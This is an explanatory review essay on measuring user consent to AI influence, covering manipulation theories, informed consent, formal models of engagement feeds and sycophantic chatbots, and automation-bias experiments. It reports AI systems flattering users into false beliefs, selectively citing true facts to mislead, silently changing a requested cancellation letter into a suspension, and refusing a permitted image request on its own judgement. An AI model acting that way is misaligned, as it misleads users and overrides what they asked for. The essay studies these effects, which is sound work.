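# Measuring how far users consent to being steered by persuasive AI systems

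## What it means to consent to influence by an AI system

Chatbots, writing assistants and recommendation feeds influence what people believe, what they decide and how they spend their time. People often want this influence, as when they ask for advice and want it to make a difference. But they also accept wrong answers and flattering judgements from these systems, or spend long evenings watching the videos they recommend, when they could fairly easily have refused. Computer scientists, psychologists, philosophers and lawyers have studied this behaviour under different names, and they disagree about whether a user who yields is making a choice or losing one. The underlying question about consent is when going along with a system amounts to authorising its influence, and what evidence could show that it did.

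Three invented cases show the range of influence this section covers. A bookkeeper asks a chatbot for a tax deadline, gets the wrong date and files late, although one search would have found the tax office's own page. A man tells a chatbot about a quarrel with his sister and asks, "Am I wrong?" The first reply is mixed, so he adds detail, rephrases and asks again, and on the fourth attempt the chatbot takes his side. A student opens a video feed at eleven at night, meaning to watch for ten minutes, and closes it at half past twelve, annoyed.

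Nobody forced any of them, and each could have done otherwise with a little effort. Whether any of them consented is harder to say.

### Persuasion, manipulation and reliance

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), defines persuasion, the broadest term, as any influence directed at changing a person's beliefs or behaviour. Rational persuasion is the benign kind. It offers facts and reasons, and it succeeds only if they survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation is persuasion that bypasses or weakens the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. On this view, the process of manipulation is harmful even when it fails or leaves the target no worse off, so a study that counts only bad outcomes will miss some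 of the harm.

Coercion means narrowing a person's options until only one is rational, as with a threat. Nudging, a term from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, means steering people's choices by arranging the setting in which they make them, while leaving their options open. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts healthier food at eye level.

Reliance, by contrast, is the user's act of letting a system's output determine their own answer or action. Overreliance is relying on an output that is wrong. The bookkeeper overrelied on the chatbot when she didn't catch its error, but nothing in her case suggests that anyone manipulated her. Experiments that measure how often people follow bad advice therefore do not by themselves measure manipulation, though journalists and even researchers easily confuse the two.

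### Rival accounts of manipulation

Philosophers agree on many examples of manipulation, such as guilt trips, gaslighting and playing on a fear, but disagree about what makes them manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in March 2026) roughly groups theories by whether they define manipulation as bypassing reason, trickery or pressure. It also notes that some philosophers doubt any definition will cover all the examples.

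Robert Noggle proposed a trickery account of manipulation in 1996. On this account, beliefs, desires and emotions have standards to meet. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice at hand, and an emotion should fit the situation. To manipulate someone is to try to make these states fall short. If the man was in fact unfair to his sister, he leaves the chat with a false belief and misplaced indignation, though it is less clear that anyone *tried* to give him them. Nagging and peer pressure are hard for the account to explain, since they can work on a person whose beliefs and feelings meet these standards. Noggle replies in a 2025 book that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that acting against one's own better judgement is also a mistake. That description fits the student at midnight well, but the encyclopedia entry leaves open whether pressure really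 works this way.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in someone's decision-making. The person isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it, which explains why people who find out afterwards feel "played". It also explains why Susser and colleagues worry so much about data-driven platforms, which can learn a user's weak spots and adjust what they show while the user is looking.

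The philosopher Michael Klenk argues in *(Online) Manipulation* that influence does not have to be hidden to be manipulative. He describes an expert in online advertising who, nearing thirty, starts to see advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If manipulation had to be hidden, her case would not count as manipulation. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, whether an act is manipulative depends on whether the victim sees through it. This makes it easy to say that victims ought to have seen through it, and to favor policies that educate the public over policies that restrain the people doing the influencing.

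Susser and colleagues offer a reply of sorts. They argue that once people know about an influence, they can take it into account like any other, so attempts at manipulation fail when exposed. The dispute therefore depends on how people actually respond to influences they know about. Some of these influences may well lose their force. The advertising expert is invented, but it would be rash to assume that nobody is like her.

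On Klenk's own definition, an influencer manipulates by aiming to get someone to do, think or feel something while disregarding whether the means chosen will reveal to that person any reasons for it. Klenk first called this disregard "carelessness". *Rethinking Manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) explains that Klenk changed the word to "indifference" because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators take great care. The later version also replaces intention with function. It therefore counts YouTube's "watch next" recommendations as manipulative even if no engineer wished anyone ill, because they serve to keep people watching and nothing in how the software picks a video depends on whether the viewer has a reason to watch it. The definition is broad enough to imply that parents manipulate small children all the time, which Klenk accepts, treating "manipulation" as a neutral word. Klenk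 also admits that keeping the account from covering too much generative AI remains a challenge.

What investigators need to measure depends on which theory of manipulation they choose. If manipulation is hidden influence, a survey of what users know is directly relevant. If manipulation is indifference to reasons, asking users reveals very little, and investigators have to examine how the system selects its outputs. The definition in Akbulut and colleagues falls between the two and suits experiments better than either, because it applies whether or not the person noticed the influence.

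None of the accounts implies that a manipulated person lacks control of themselves. Klenk and Hancock (2019) argue in *Autonomy and online manipulation* that a person can be manipulated and still be fully autonomous, and that anyone who thinks a technology reduces autonomy has to show it empirically.

### The conditions of consent

The most developed theory of consent comes from medicine. In *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of their history of informed consent, Faden and Beauchamp (1986) argue that the elements lawyers and doctors usually list, namely disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and consent, make a poor definition. A physician about to undergo a familiar operation can give informed consent even if nobody has disclosed anything to her. On their account, a person gives informed consent when she intentionally *authorises* someone to act, with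 substantial understanding and substantially free of control by others.

Authorising is more than agreeing. A person who authorises an action hands over the authority to carry it out, takes on some of the responsibility for what follows, and must understand that they are doing so. A child who submits to a spanking from the school principal goes along with it but gives no permission, and patients often submit to doctors in the same way.

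Faden and Beauchamp distinguish this from a second sense of "informed consent", which is consent that satisfies an institution's rules. They cite a North Carolina statute under which a signed form counted as valid if a reasonable person would have understood it, even if the patient who signed it had not. Most consent on the internet is of this second kind.

They also limited the term to medicine and research, though they granted that it could be extended to any substantially autonomous authorisation. Extending it to influence raises problems with every condition.

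A surgeon can describe an operation beforehand, but the operator of a video feed can usually disclose only in general terms what the feed will do. The operator can state that the software ranks videos by expected viewing time, but may not know how that will affect one student on one night, because the effect depends on what she watches along the way.

Understanding is also difficult because the influence may act on the judgement a person would use to assess it. Influence can therefore become harder to understand as it succeeds, which is not normally true of surgery. The man who asks "Am I wrong?" may know about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users more than the evidence warrants. But to apply that knowledge, he would have to suspect that this particular agreement is flattery, just when the chatbot has given him four paragraphs on why he is right.

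Voluntariness requires the substantial absence of control, and control comes in degrees. Faden and Beauchamp give the example of a patient who takes a drug because refusing would upset the doctor. He could refuse, but it would be awkward. A feed that automatically starts the next video exerts a much weaker pressure, but does so repeatedly. A viewer's decision at eleven to spend the evening watching is better evidence of consent than the absence of a decision at midnight, when the feed's influence is keeping her there. Competence also varies over time. Faden and Beauchamp treat it as the ability to perform a particular task at a particular time, so a person may be competent to decide about her viewing in the afternoon and less so when exhausted.

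Authorisation has a scope. One can authorise another person broadly, within general guidelines, or for one narrow procedure. The bookkeeper plausibly authorised the chatbot to look up a date, but that doesn't mean she authorised it to settle the question without her checking. Quite possibly she never thought about the difference.

### Consent, acquiescence and endorsement

Consent to use a product and consent to influence look alike in a usage log, but they are different. A person consents to use a product by opening an account and accepting the terms. Consenting to influence means knowingly and voluntarily authorising a system to shape one's beliefs, choices or time. The student has certainly consented to use the product, but whether she has consented to influence depends on facts that the terms of service don't record.

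To acquiesce is to go along with an influence without having authorised it. People can do so without distress or even reluctance. They acquiesce in most of the influences around them because they are busy with other things.

A person endorses an influence when she approves of it afterwards, on reflection, knowing how it worked and what it did. She can endorse an influence she never consented to. The Stanford entry gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into a class that later opens up her career, and the student might well be glad of it. Consent can also exist without endorsement, as when someone asks an app to be ruthless about his spending and regrets it within a week. Because specific disclosure beforehand is so often impossible, later endorsement may be the best evidence available, but it can't turn acquiescence into consent. Endorsement also raises the same difficulty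 about understanding, because the system may have helped to form the opinions behind the person's approval.

### Four questions for a measurement

From these conditions one can derive what a study would have to find out about somebody who yielded to a system:

1. Did the user know of the influence?
2. Could the user have resisted it at a reasonable cost in effort, time and knowledge?
3. Did the user choose not to?
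4. Would the user endorse the influence on reflection?

The question about knowledge comes from the disclosure and understanding elements of informed consent, and the question about how hard it is to resist comes from voluntariness. The question about choice is included because authorisation is an intentional act, and failing to act may not be intentional. Endorsement is not part of Faden and Beauchamp's definition, but it is included because influence, unlike surgery, is hard to describe in advance.

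A user's failure to resist is not enough to answer any of these questions. Suppose four bookkeepers copy the same wrong date from a chatbot. The first has no idea that chatbots get dates wrong. The second knows, but has two hundred filings to finish that day and would need hours to check them all. The third knows and has time to spare, but doesn't think to check. Only the fourth consented, because she decided months ago to trust the chatbot for small clients and pay the occasional fine. Their acts look identical in the log, so a researcher with no other evidence would have to guess who consented. The third bookkeeper could have checked, but it doesn't follow that the late filing is wholly her fault, which is the inference Klenk warned against.

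A user's final approval can be weak evidence that they consented to an AI system's influence. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) reports an experiment with 360 people in the United States, who played investors and used an AI assistant to write a letter supporting a startup. When the lead investor pulled out, all of them chose to withdraw too and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. For 60 participants, the assistant instead wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, and nothing flagged the change. The full text was on the screen and they could ask for revisions, but 45 of the 60 sent the suspension letter and seven sent a cancellation. When the assistant wrote the cancellation letter as asked, 53 of 60 participants sent it.

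Of the 45, 11 still said they wanted to cancel when Yang asked afterwards, so they had sent a letter that didn't request what they wanted. The other 34 now said they preferred suspension. This is harder to interpret, because Yang asked only after they had sent the letter, and because 26 of the 60 people who got a proper cancellation letter also came to prefer suspension. The assistant followed a fixed script and the money was imaginary, so the rate is weak evidence about other settings. Perhaps most tellingly, the altered letter felt like ordinary help to the people who got it. They rated the assistant as questioning their decision hardly more than people who got the correct letter did (2.57 against 2.52 on a seven-point scale).

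### The case for deference

A serious objection to this line of inquiry is that adults defer all the time, and sensibly, as when they take their mechanic's word about the brakes. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could autonomously authorise a physician to make *all* the decisions about treatment, and they count this as informed consent, if an uncommon form of it. An observer who saw that patient accept one recommendation after another without a question might mistake this for submission. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), whose framework in *Who's in Charge?* covers "disempowerment" in chatbot conversations, also say that deference is not inherently a problem. They allow that users' liking for some of the conversations they flag could reflect a real wish to defer.

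The objection is also political. Critics sometimes call a practice manipulative because they assume that nobody sensible would choose it, so something must have tampered with the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that worries about manipulation can themselves be used to override people's choices, particularly those of people outside the elite. Someone who likes watching three hours of cooking videos doesn't owe a researcher an explanation. The philosopher Sarah Buss goes further and argues that an autonomous person would not always refuse manipulation, since courtship, for example, involves a good deal of it.

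Much of this is right, and a measure that scored every uncorrected error or late night as harm would be paternalistic and inaccurate. But the argument holds only if users defer knowingly, and they can show that they do. In one public report that Yang collected, a programmer who wanted to learn told an assistant at the start of a project never to hand over complete code. When the programmer later asked for a complete class, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. In another report, an assistant refused to make one more image because it judged from the user's earlier requests that the user was procrastinating. Both assistants overrode a current instruction because of earlier messages, but only the programmer had authorised this.

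Medicine is a weaker precedent for deference than it first appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* recounts how the modern doctrine replaced an older ethos of trust in the doctor's decisions, often based on the assumption that "doctor knows best". Patients may still defer, but they now defer to someone whose job is their health and who has to ask first, and they accept responsibility for the result only on the understanding that the doctor isn't negligent. The student's feed is designed to keep her watching. If she knows that, could stop without much trouble, and says the next morning that an hour and a half of videos was what she needed, then she deferred as freely as any patient. So far the only evidence is the time she closed the app, which doesn't show whether she met those conditions.

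## Mathematical models of users who could resist but do not

In a mathematical model, the modeller decides what the user wants, then works out what the user would do and how much of that a platform would see. This makes models useful for finding out whether behaviour could reveal consent if data were unlimited. They can't show how many real people resemble the modelled user.

### A viewer of two minds

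Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled a user with two decision-making systems who watches a stream of items, such as videos. The impulsive system reacts only to the item on the screen. If the item appeals to it, the user moves to the next one without considering whether to stop. If not, the reflective system, which looks ahead, decides whether to continue. The reflective system also decides whether to open the app in the first place.

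Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective system, for as long as that system wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could be doing in the time an item takes.
- *q*, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective system still wants more.
- *p*, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive system.

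A session has two phases. While the reflective system wants more, the user gains *v* − *W* per item, and this lasts for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average. After that the videos are worth nothing to her and each one costs her *W*, but she can't leave until an item fails to grip the impulsive system. That takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. So:

Session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

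If welfare would be negative, the reflective system foresees this and she never opens the app.

The platform in the model observes session length but not welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that it aims to make its users happy and treats long sessions as a sign of happiness, so greed causes none of the problems in the model.

Suppose the platform can show either bicycle-repair lessons or prank clips, with *W* = 1 and *v* = 3 for both. The lessons have a long span and do not appeal to the impulsive system. The prank clips soon become boring but are hard to stop watching.

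| Feed | *q* | *p* | Videos wanted | Videos watched | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair lessons | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Prank clips | 0.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Stickier prank clips | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2 | 6 | 0 |

The lessons and the original pranks both hold her for five videos on average, so session length does not distinguish them, although the lessons are worth ten times as much to her. If an engineer then makes the pranks slightly stickier, sessions grow to six videos and the pranks appear to be the better product, but she now gains nothing from her visits. If *p* increases any further, she stops opening the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. The platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse as users went "cold turkey".

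They also prove that the most engaging feed can differ from the best one only if it is more moreish, or if it has a longer span and a lower value. The second case can arise even when the viewer has no impulsive system (*p* = 0). For example, she might watch two good lessons (*v* = 3, *q* = 0.5) for a welfare of 4, or five padded ones (*v* = 1.5, *q* = 0.8) for a welfare of 2.5. She freely chooses every padded lesson, given what is on offer. Maximising engagement serves users nearly as well as possible if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. Where more moreish videos are also more enjoyable, making a feed more moreish can raise welfare up to a point.

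Session length alone is therefore weak evidence of consent, but other data could help. The platform could ask people how many videos they had wanted to watch, and the lesson viewer would answer five and the prank viewer two. It could also check whether satisfaction falls as sessions get longer, or whether sessions are getting longer while fewer people visit.

A platform could also insert breaks. Kleinberg and colleagues treat a break as an item with little grip and little value that does nothing to satisfy the wish for content, and they show that a mixed feed behaves like the average of the items in it. Suppose breaks with no grip or value fill a random fifth of the slots. The prank viewer now watches 3.2 clips per session instead of five, and her welfare rises from 1 to 2. The lesson viewer still watches five lessons, but her welfare falls from 10 to 8.75 because the breaks waste her time.

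The prank viewer's drop from 5 to 3.2 is an example of unused resistance, which is the gap between how much users resist by default and how much comparable users resist when someone gives them a reason to or an easier way to do it. A platform could measure this gap with an ordinary randomised test. A gap of zero wouldn't prove that users were content. For example, breaks would not shorten the padded lessons, because that viewer stays only for lack of better lessons.

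In the model, the prank viewer knows what an average visit is worth and opens the app because the two clips she wants bring her 4, while the three she doesn't want take away only 3 in total. A defender of the platform could say that she therefore consented to the unwanted clips, much as a patient accepts a side effect. This defence depends on the assumption that the reflective system correctly predicts its own lapses, so it doesn't cover a student who wrongly believes every night that she will stop after ten minutes. Even the user who predicts correctly accepts the extra clips only because nobody offers her the pranks with an easy place to stop.

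Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the reflective system's preferences are the user's actual ones. Session data can't test this assumption, because someone who gave the impulsive system's preferences equal weight would interpret the same viewing as the user getting what she wanted. The model also leaves out habit, since its user doesn't change however much she watches. Measuring how far people's stated wishes differ from their clicks requires field studies.

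### The cost of retraining a feed

The prank viewer can protect herself only by staying away. The user in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) has better protection because she can turn down individual suggestions and the algorithm learns from her refusals. Her reflective system decides whether to accept a suggestion, and her impulsive system determines how long she then stays with it.

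One of Shirali's examples is a person who plays music while working. She wants calm music, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are gripping and distracting. Everyone listens to the singer for longer than to calm music. Some listeners are also better off with the singer, while others, like her, are better off with calm music. The algorithm maximises listening time and uses each acceptance or refusal to estimate which type of listener someone is. Listeners who prefer the singer never refuse those songs, so if she refuses one, the algorithm can infer that she wants calm music.

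Suppose the algorithm suggests the singer by default. Let *a* be her reward from accepting the singer and *b* her larger reward from the calm music. If she always accepts, she gets *a* every time. If she refuses once, she gets nothing that time and *b* every time afterwards. Over *n* suggestions that makes *na* against (*n* − 1)*b*, so refusing pays off once *n* exceeds *b*/(*b* − *a*). Shirali derives the same threshold for a user who discounts each later reward by a factor γ, and whose effective planning horizon is therefore 1/(1 − γ):

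1/(1 − γ) > *b*/(*b* − *a*)

This minimum horizon is Shirali's "burden of alignment". A listener who plans at least that far ahead trains the algorithm to suit her, while one who doesn't accepts whatever it suggests and so ends up serving the algorithm's objective.

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer is worth 8, she has to plan five suggestions ahead. She has to plan ten ahead if the singer is worth 9, and a hundred ahead if the singer is worth 9.9.

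A short-sighted listener and a devoted fan both accept every song a singer offers, so their records of acceptances are identical. But the listener would have preferred something else and could have got it by refusing once. A platform that treated acceptance as consent would wrongly conclude that the listener had consented, as the fan had.

Whether a user can resist depends on how much she can reasonably be expected to give up, which is hard to say without a unit. The burden is a natural candidate because it is a horizon counted in suggestions, which researchers could compare across platforms. It measures how many suggestions it takes for the benefits of resisting to make up for what the listener gives up, which in this model is always one suggestion. When the singer is worth 9.9, this takes a hundred suggestions because the listener has almost nothing to gain, so there is no cause for concern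 if she lets the singer play. Researchers would therefore have to report the burden alongside the gain, *b* − *a*.

The number also depends on the generous assumption that the algorithm can learn enough from a single refusal, because Shirali's algorithm starts with a description of how each type of listener behaves. If a real service needed twenty refusals before it changed course, then by the same arithmetic the listener would need a hundred suggestions, rather than five, to make up for what she lost by refusing. Researchers could use test accounts to count how many refusals a service needs, and that count may well matter more than anything else in the formula. The model also leaves out the effort of becoming informed, because it assumes the listener already knows her own rewards and knows that the algorithm learns from her refusals.

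The threshold applies only when other listeners' tastes make the algorithm strongly favour the singer. If enough listeners share the user's taste and would refuse the singer's songs, the algorithm suggests calm music from the start, and how far ahead the user plans no longer matters. The same person could find one service easy to steer and another nearly impossible, so it would be a mistake to treat the difficulty of resisting as a trait of the user.

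Shirali then adds a small button that the listener can press to show disinterest. Pressing it costs her a little effort, *c*, and brings her no direct reward. Let *s* be the time she spends on calm music once she accepts it, as a fraction of the time she spends on the singer. With the button, the required horizon becomes:

(*b* − *sa* + *c*)/(*b* − *a*)

With *b* = 10, *a* = 8, *s* = 0.5 and *c* = 1, this comes to 3.5 suggestions, down from five. The button helps because it lets her signal her preference without refusing the singer every time. She can click the button and accept the singer just under half the time, which is little enough that the algorithm gains more listening by switching to calm music. The first suggestion is then worth about 4 to her, minus 1 for the click, whereas a refusal would have been worth nothing.

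Shirali concludes that even a small costly signal can reduce the burden considerably. But by the same formula, the benefit shrinks as the tempting content holds people longer. If the listener stays with calm music only a tenth as long as with the singer, *sa* falls to 0.8 and a click costing 1 is worse than refusing. Rare use of the button would not show that users were happy with their suggestions, because a listener whose horizon falls short of the new threshold never presses it, however much she would have preferred the calm music.

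### An ideal reasoner and a flattering chatbot

Impulse and impatience explain why the viewer and the listener yield. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who has neither trait and updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory prescribes. The model is meant to explain "delusional spiralling", in which people come out of long chatbot conversations convinced of outlandish things. One of the paper's cases is Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed that he was living in a false universe.

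The simulated conversation concerns a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Suppose the truth is that they are safe. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts that bear on the question. Each points towards the truth with probability 3/5 and away from it with probability 2/5.
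3. The chatbot replies. With probability π it is sycophantic and makes whichever claim best supports the opinion she has just voiced, whether or not the claim is true. Otherwise it reports one of the two facts at random.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The chatbot agrees with whatever the user said last and does not promote a conclusion of its own. Chandra and colleagues started the user at 50% confidence in the falsehood and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each for every value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood at any point. They cite other researchers' estimate that π is between 50% and 70% for leading models as a rough guide to realistic values.

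The naive user doesn't know about sycophancy and treats every reply as an impartial report. A reply suggesting danger has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so it multiplies her odds on danger by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. A reply suggesting safety divides them by 1.5, so only the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of reply matters. She starts at even odds, and a net one reply suggesting danger raises her belief in danger to 60%. A net five raise it to 88%. After a net eleven her odds are about 86 to 1, just short of the threshold, and after twelve they are about 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

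With an impartial chatbot, she would get there only after a run of misleading facts, which has a probability of (2/3)^12, or less than 0.8%. Sycophancy makes such runs common because the surer she is that vaccines are dangerous, the more often she says so and the more often the chatbot backs her up, which makes her surer still. At π = 1, half of the simulated users reached 99% confidence in the falsehood, and the rate was already significantly above the impartial baseline at π = 0.1. A chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion, also misled some users, but fewer than the sycophantic one at every value of π above zero.

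Chandra and colleagues then limited the sycophantic chatbot to true statements. This lowered the rate of spiralling, but the rate still rose with π, and the increase was again significant from π = 0.1. The chatbot could still mislead users by choosing which true fact to report. With two facts to choose from, the chance that at least one points the wrong way is 1 − (3/5)², or 64%, whereas an impartial choice between them points the wrong way only 40% of the time. With ten facts, the chance of finding a misleading one is more than 99%.

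Their informed user knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic but not how often. She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then estimates π while also trying to work out the truth about vaccines. This greatly reduces her rate of spiralling, to on the order of 1% at most. The rate is still significantly above the baseline when π is between 0.1 and 0.5, but falls at higher values because constant flattery is easy to spot. The chatbot limited to true statements misleads her somewhat more than the one that invents things, probably because, as Chandra and colleagues suggest, selective facts are harder to detect than fabrications.

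The "ideal Bayesians" of the title need some qualification. Ville's inequality, a general theorem about Bayesian updating, implies that a reasoner with even prior odds and a correct model of her source becomes 99% sure of a falsehood in at most about one conversation in 99, averaged over the sycophancy rates she thought possible. This limit holds however cleverly the chatbot flatters her. The dramatic spirals all occur in the naive user, who reasons perfectly from the false premise that the chatbot is impartial. For the informed user, sycophancy increases a small risk. That increase can still matter at scale, and Chandra and colleagues quote OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's remark that 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

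The simulated user also can't ask a friend, look anything up or close the chat, so the model can't show what she would have had to do or give up to resist. It does support the claim that a user can yield to a flatterer without lazy or wishful thinking.

### From a warning to consent

The informed user understands completely the warning that the chatbot tends to agree with people, never forgets it and applies it without error, yet the flattery still sways her some of the time. She is the best possible case for a company that might argue that it warned its users, and that those who kept using the chatbot accepted the risk. Real users do worse than she does, as when Torres eventually suspected that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling.

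Chandra and colleagues compare her situation to a classic result in economics. In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether someone can benefit from steering a perfectly rational person who knows exactly what is going on. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to be right. Both know that 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate but must report the result honestly.

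Without an investigation the judge would acquit everyone, since each defendant is probably innocent, and with a perfect one she would convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that flags every guilty defendant and each innocent one with probability 3/7. It flags 30 guilty and 30 innocent people, so a flagged defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the judge settles ties in the prosecutor's favour, so she convicts all 60, knowing that only 30 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

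The judge makes no mistake in this. Her belief in guilt is 50% for 60 defendants and zero for the other 40, which averages to the 30% she started with. Rational updating requires only that the average stay the same, so the prosecutor can arrange the individual beliefs so that as many as possible are just high enough for her to convict. Her verdicts are right in 70 cases out of 100, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence. The investigation has won the prosecutor 60 convictions without making her verdicts any more accurate.

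The judge knows about the influence, and she could acquit everyone without being wrong any more often. But she can't order a different investigation. She never authorised this one, and her verdicts are only her best response to evidence gathered in a way someone else chose. A warning can therefore establish that users know about an influence, which is one condition of consent, without showing that they authorised it. If the influence still works after a warning, that doesn't prove that people misunderstood the warning, because the judge understands everything and is influenced anyway. Better evidence of consent would come from giving users a real alternative, such as a setting that makes the chatbot impartial, and seeing whether those who know about the flattery choose to keep it.

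The comparison is imperfect, mostly in ways that weaken the company's argument further. Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor can't distort or hide a result, whereas the sycophantic chatbot invents facts or withholds inconvenient ones. The judge also knows exactly how the investigation is designed, while the informed user has to guess how often the chatbot flatters her. That uncertainty matters because, in a model in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), users who correctly anticipate the flattery discount it.

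*AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) models users who can check a chatbot's answers, which the informed user could not do. The chatbot is less reliable on some topic than its company's advertising suggests, and the company wants it to look as good as advertised. Users know the company's policy for turning the chatbot's estimates into answers, but not whether they have the weaker chatbot. Truthful answers are never the company's best policy. If users check all answers equally often, the company does best to exaggerate, pushing answers away from what users expected, because a well-informed source would make bolder claims. If users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones, the best policy moves some answers towards what users already believed, because they are less likely to check those.

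Checking only the surprising answers is sensible for anyone short of time, and Cheng and Reshidi note that it can even be the best response for someone who is blamed only when she departs from the status quo. A bookkeeper who looks up only the tax deadlines that seem odd to her is resisting, and her checks would appear in a log. But if most customers check in the same way, the company gains by steering them through the answers they don't check, and they haven't authorised this just by saving time. The result depends on the company knowing how its users check and profiting from a reputation for accuracy. In the model, the company earns nothing from users' agreement itself.

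## Experiments on following wrong advice

Experiments can measure how people respond to bad advice, which modellers have to assume. Researchers can plant bad advice, count how many people follow it, and vary what participants know, how long they have, or the penalty for a mistake. Experiments are therefore the most direct evidence on whether someone who followed a system could have resisted it, but they are weaker evidence on whether that person meant to defer.

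### Automation bias in the cockpit

Psychologists studied this problem in aviation long before today's chatbots. They call it automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking other available information. Linda Skitka's 1990s NASA report *Automation* distinguishes two resulting errors. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the aid doesn't flag it. In a commission error, they follow the aid's recommendation without checking it, or despite evidence against it. For example, a bookkeeper makes a commission error by filing on the wrong date because a chatbot gave that date.

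Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft, following a target with a joystick while watching some gauges and a map. Half of them also had a computerised aid that announced events and recommended actions. Skitka warned these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. On six occasions the instruments contradicted the aid, and the students followed its recommendation 3.92 times on average; only one student never did. On six other occasions the aid failed to announce an event. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these events, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

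These students knew that the aid was fallible. They even underestimated it, putting the accuracy of its instructions at about 82% when the true figure was 94%. The information they needed was on the same screen, though the joystick task kept them busy. But students with the aid responded correctly to more of the 100 events than those without it (89 against 84), so they would have made more errors overall if it had been taken away.

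In later work, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors, and that crews of two did no better than people working alone. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review linked automation bias to complacency, in which people examine an aid less closely as they come to trust it.

### How to measure reliance

Some people who end up agreeing with wrong advice would have given the same wrong answer without it. To find out who changed their mind, researchers have participants answer a question, see the advice and then answer again. For numerical answers, the usual measure of the change is:

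Weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

This is 0 for someone who ignores the advice and 1 for someone who adopts it. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives a cruder measure that also works for answers that aren't numbers:

Switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the system / decisions with initial disagreement

Neither measure takes account of whether the advice was any good. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, therefore proposed a pair of ratios:

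Relative AI reliance = cases where the person starts wrong, gets right advice and ends up right / all cases where the person starts wrong and gets right advice

Relative self-reliance = cases where the person starts right, gets wrong advice and stays right / all cases where the person starts right and gets wrong advice

In the invented answers below, a bookkeeper says how many days each of six clients has left to file, consults a chatbot and answers again.

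| Question | Correct answer | First answer | Advice | Final answer | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | none |
| 2 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 1 |
| 3 | 60 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 14 | 14 | 28 | 28 | 1 |
| 5 | 45 | 45 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| 6 | 90 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 1 |

She already agreed with the chatbot on question 1, so that answer can't be used to measure reliance. Over the other five questions, her average weight on advice is 0.7. She switched fully to the chatbot's answer on questions 2, 4 and 6, so her switch fraction is 3/5. On questions 2 and 3, she was wrong at first and the chatbot was right. She corrected her answer on one of them, so her relative AI reliance is 1/2. On questions 4 and 5, she was right at first and the chatbot was wrong. She kept her answer on one of them, so her relative self-reliance is also 1/2. Question 6 isn't counted in either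 ratio because she and the chatbot were both wrong.

A researcher who recorded only the advice and the final answers would calculate a follow rate of 67%, because the user accepted the chatbot's answer on two of the three questions it got wrong (questions 4, 5 and 6). But the advice changed a correct answer to a wrong one only once.

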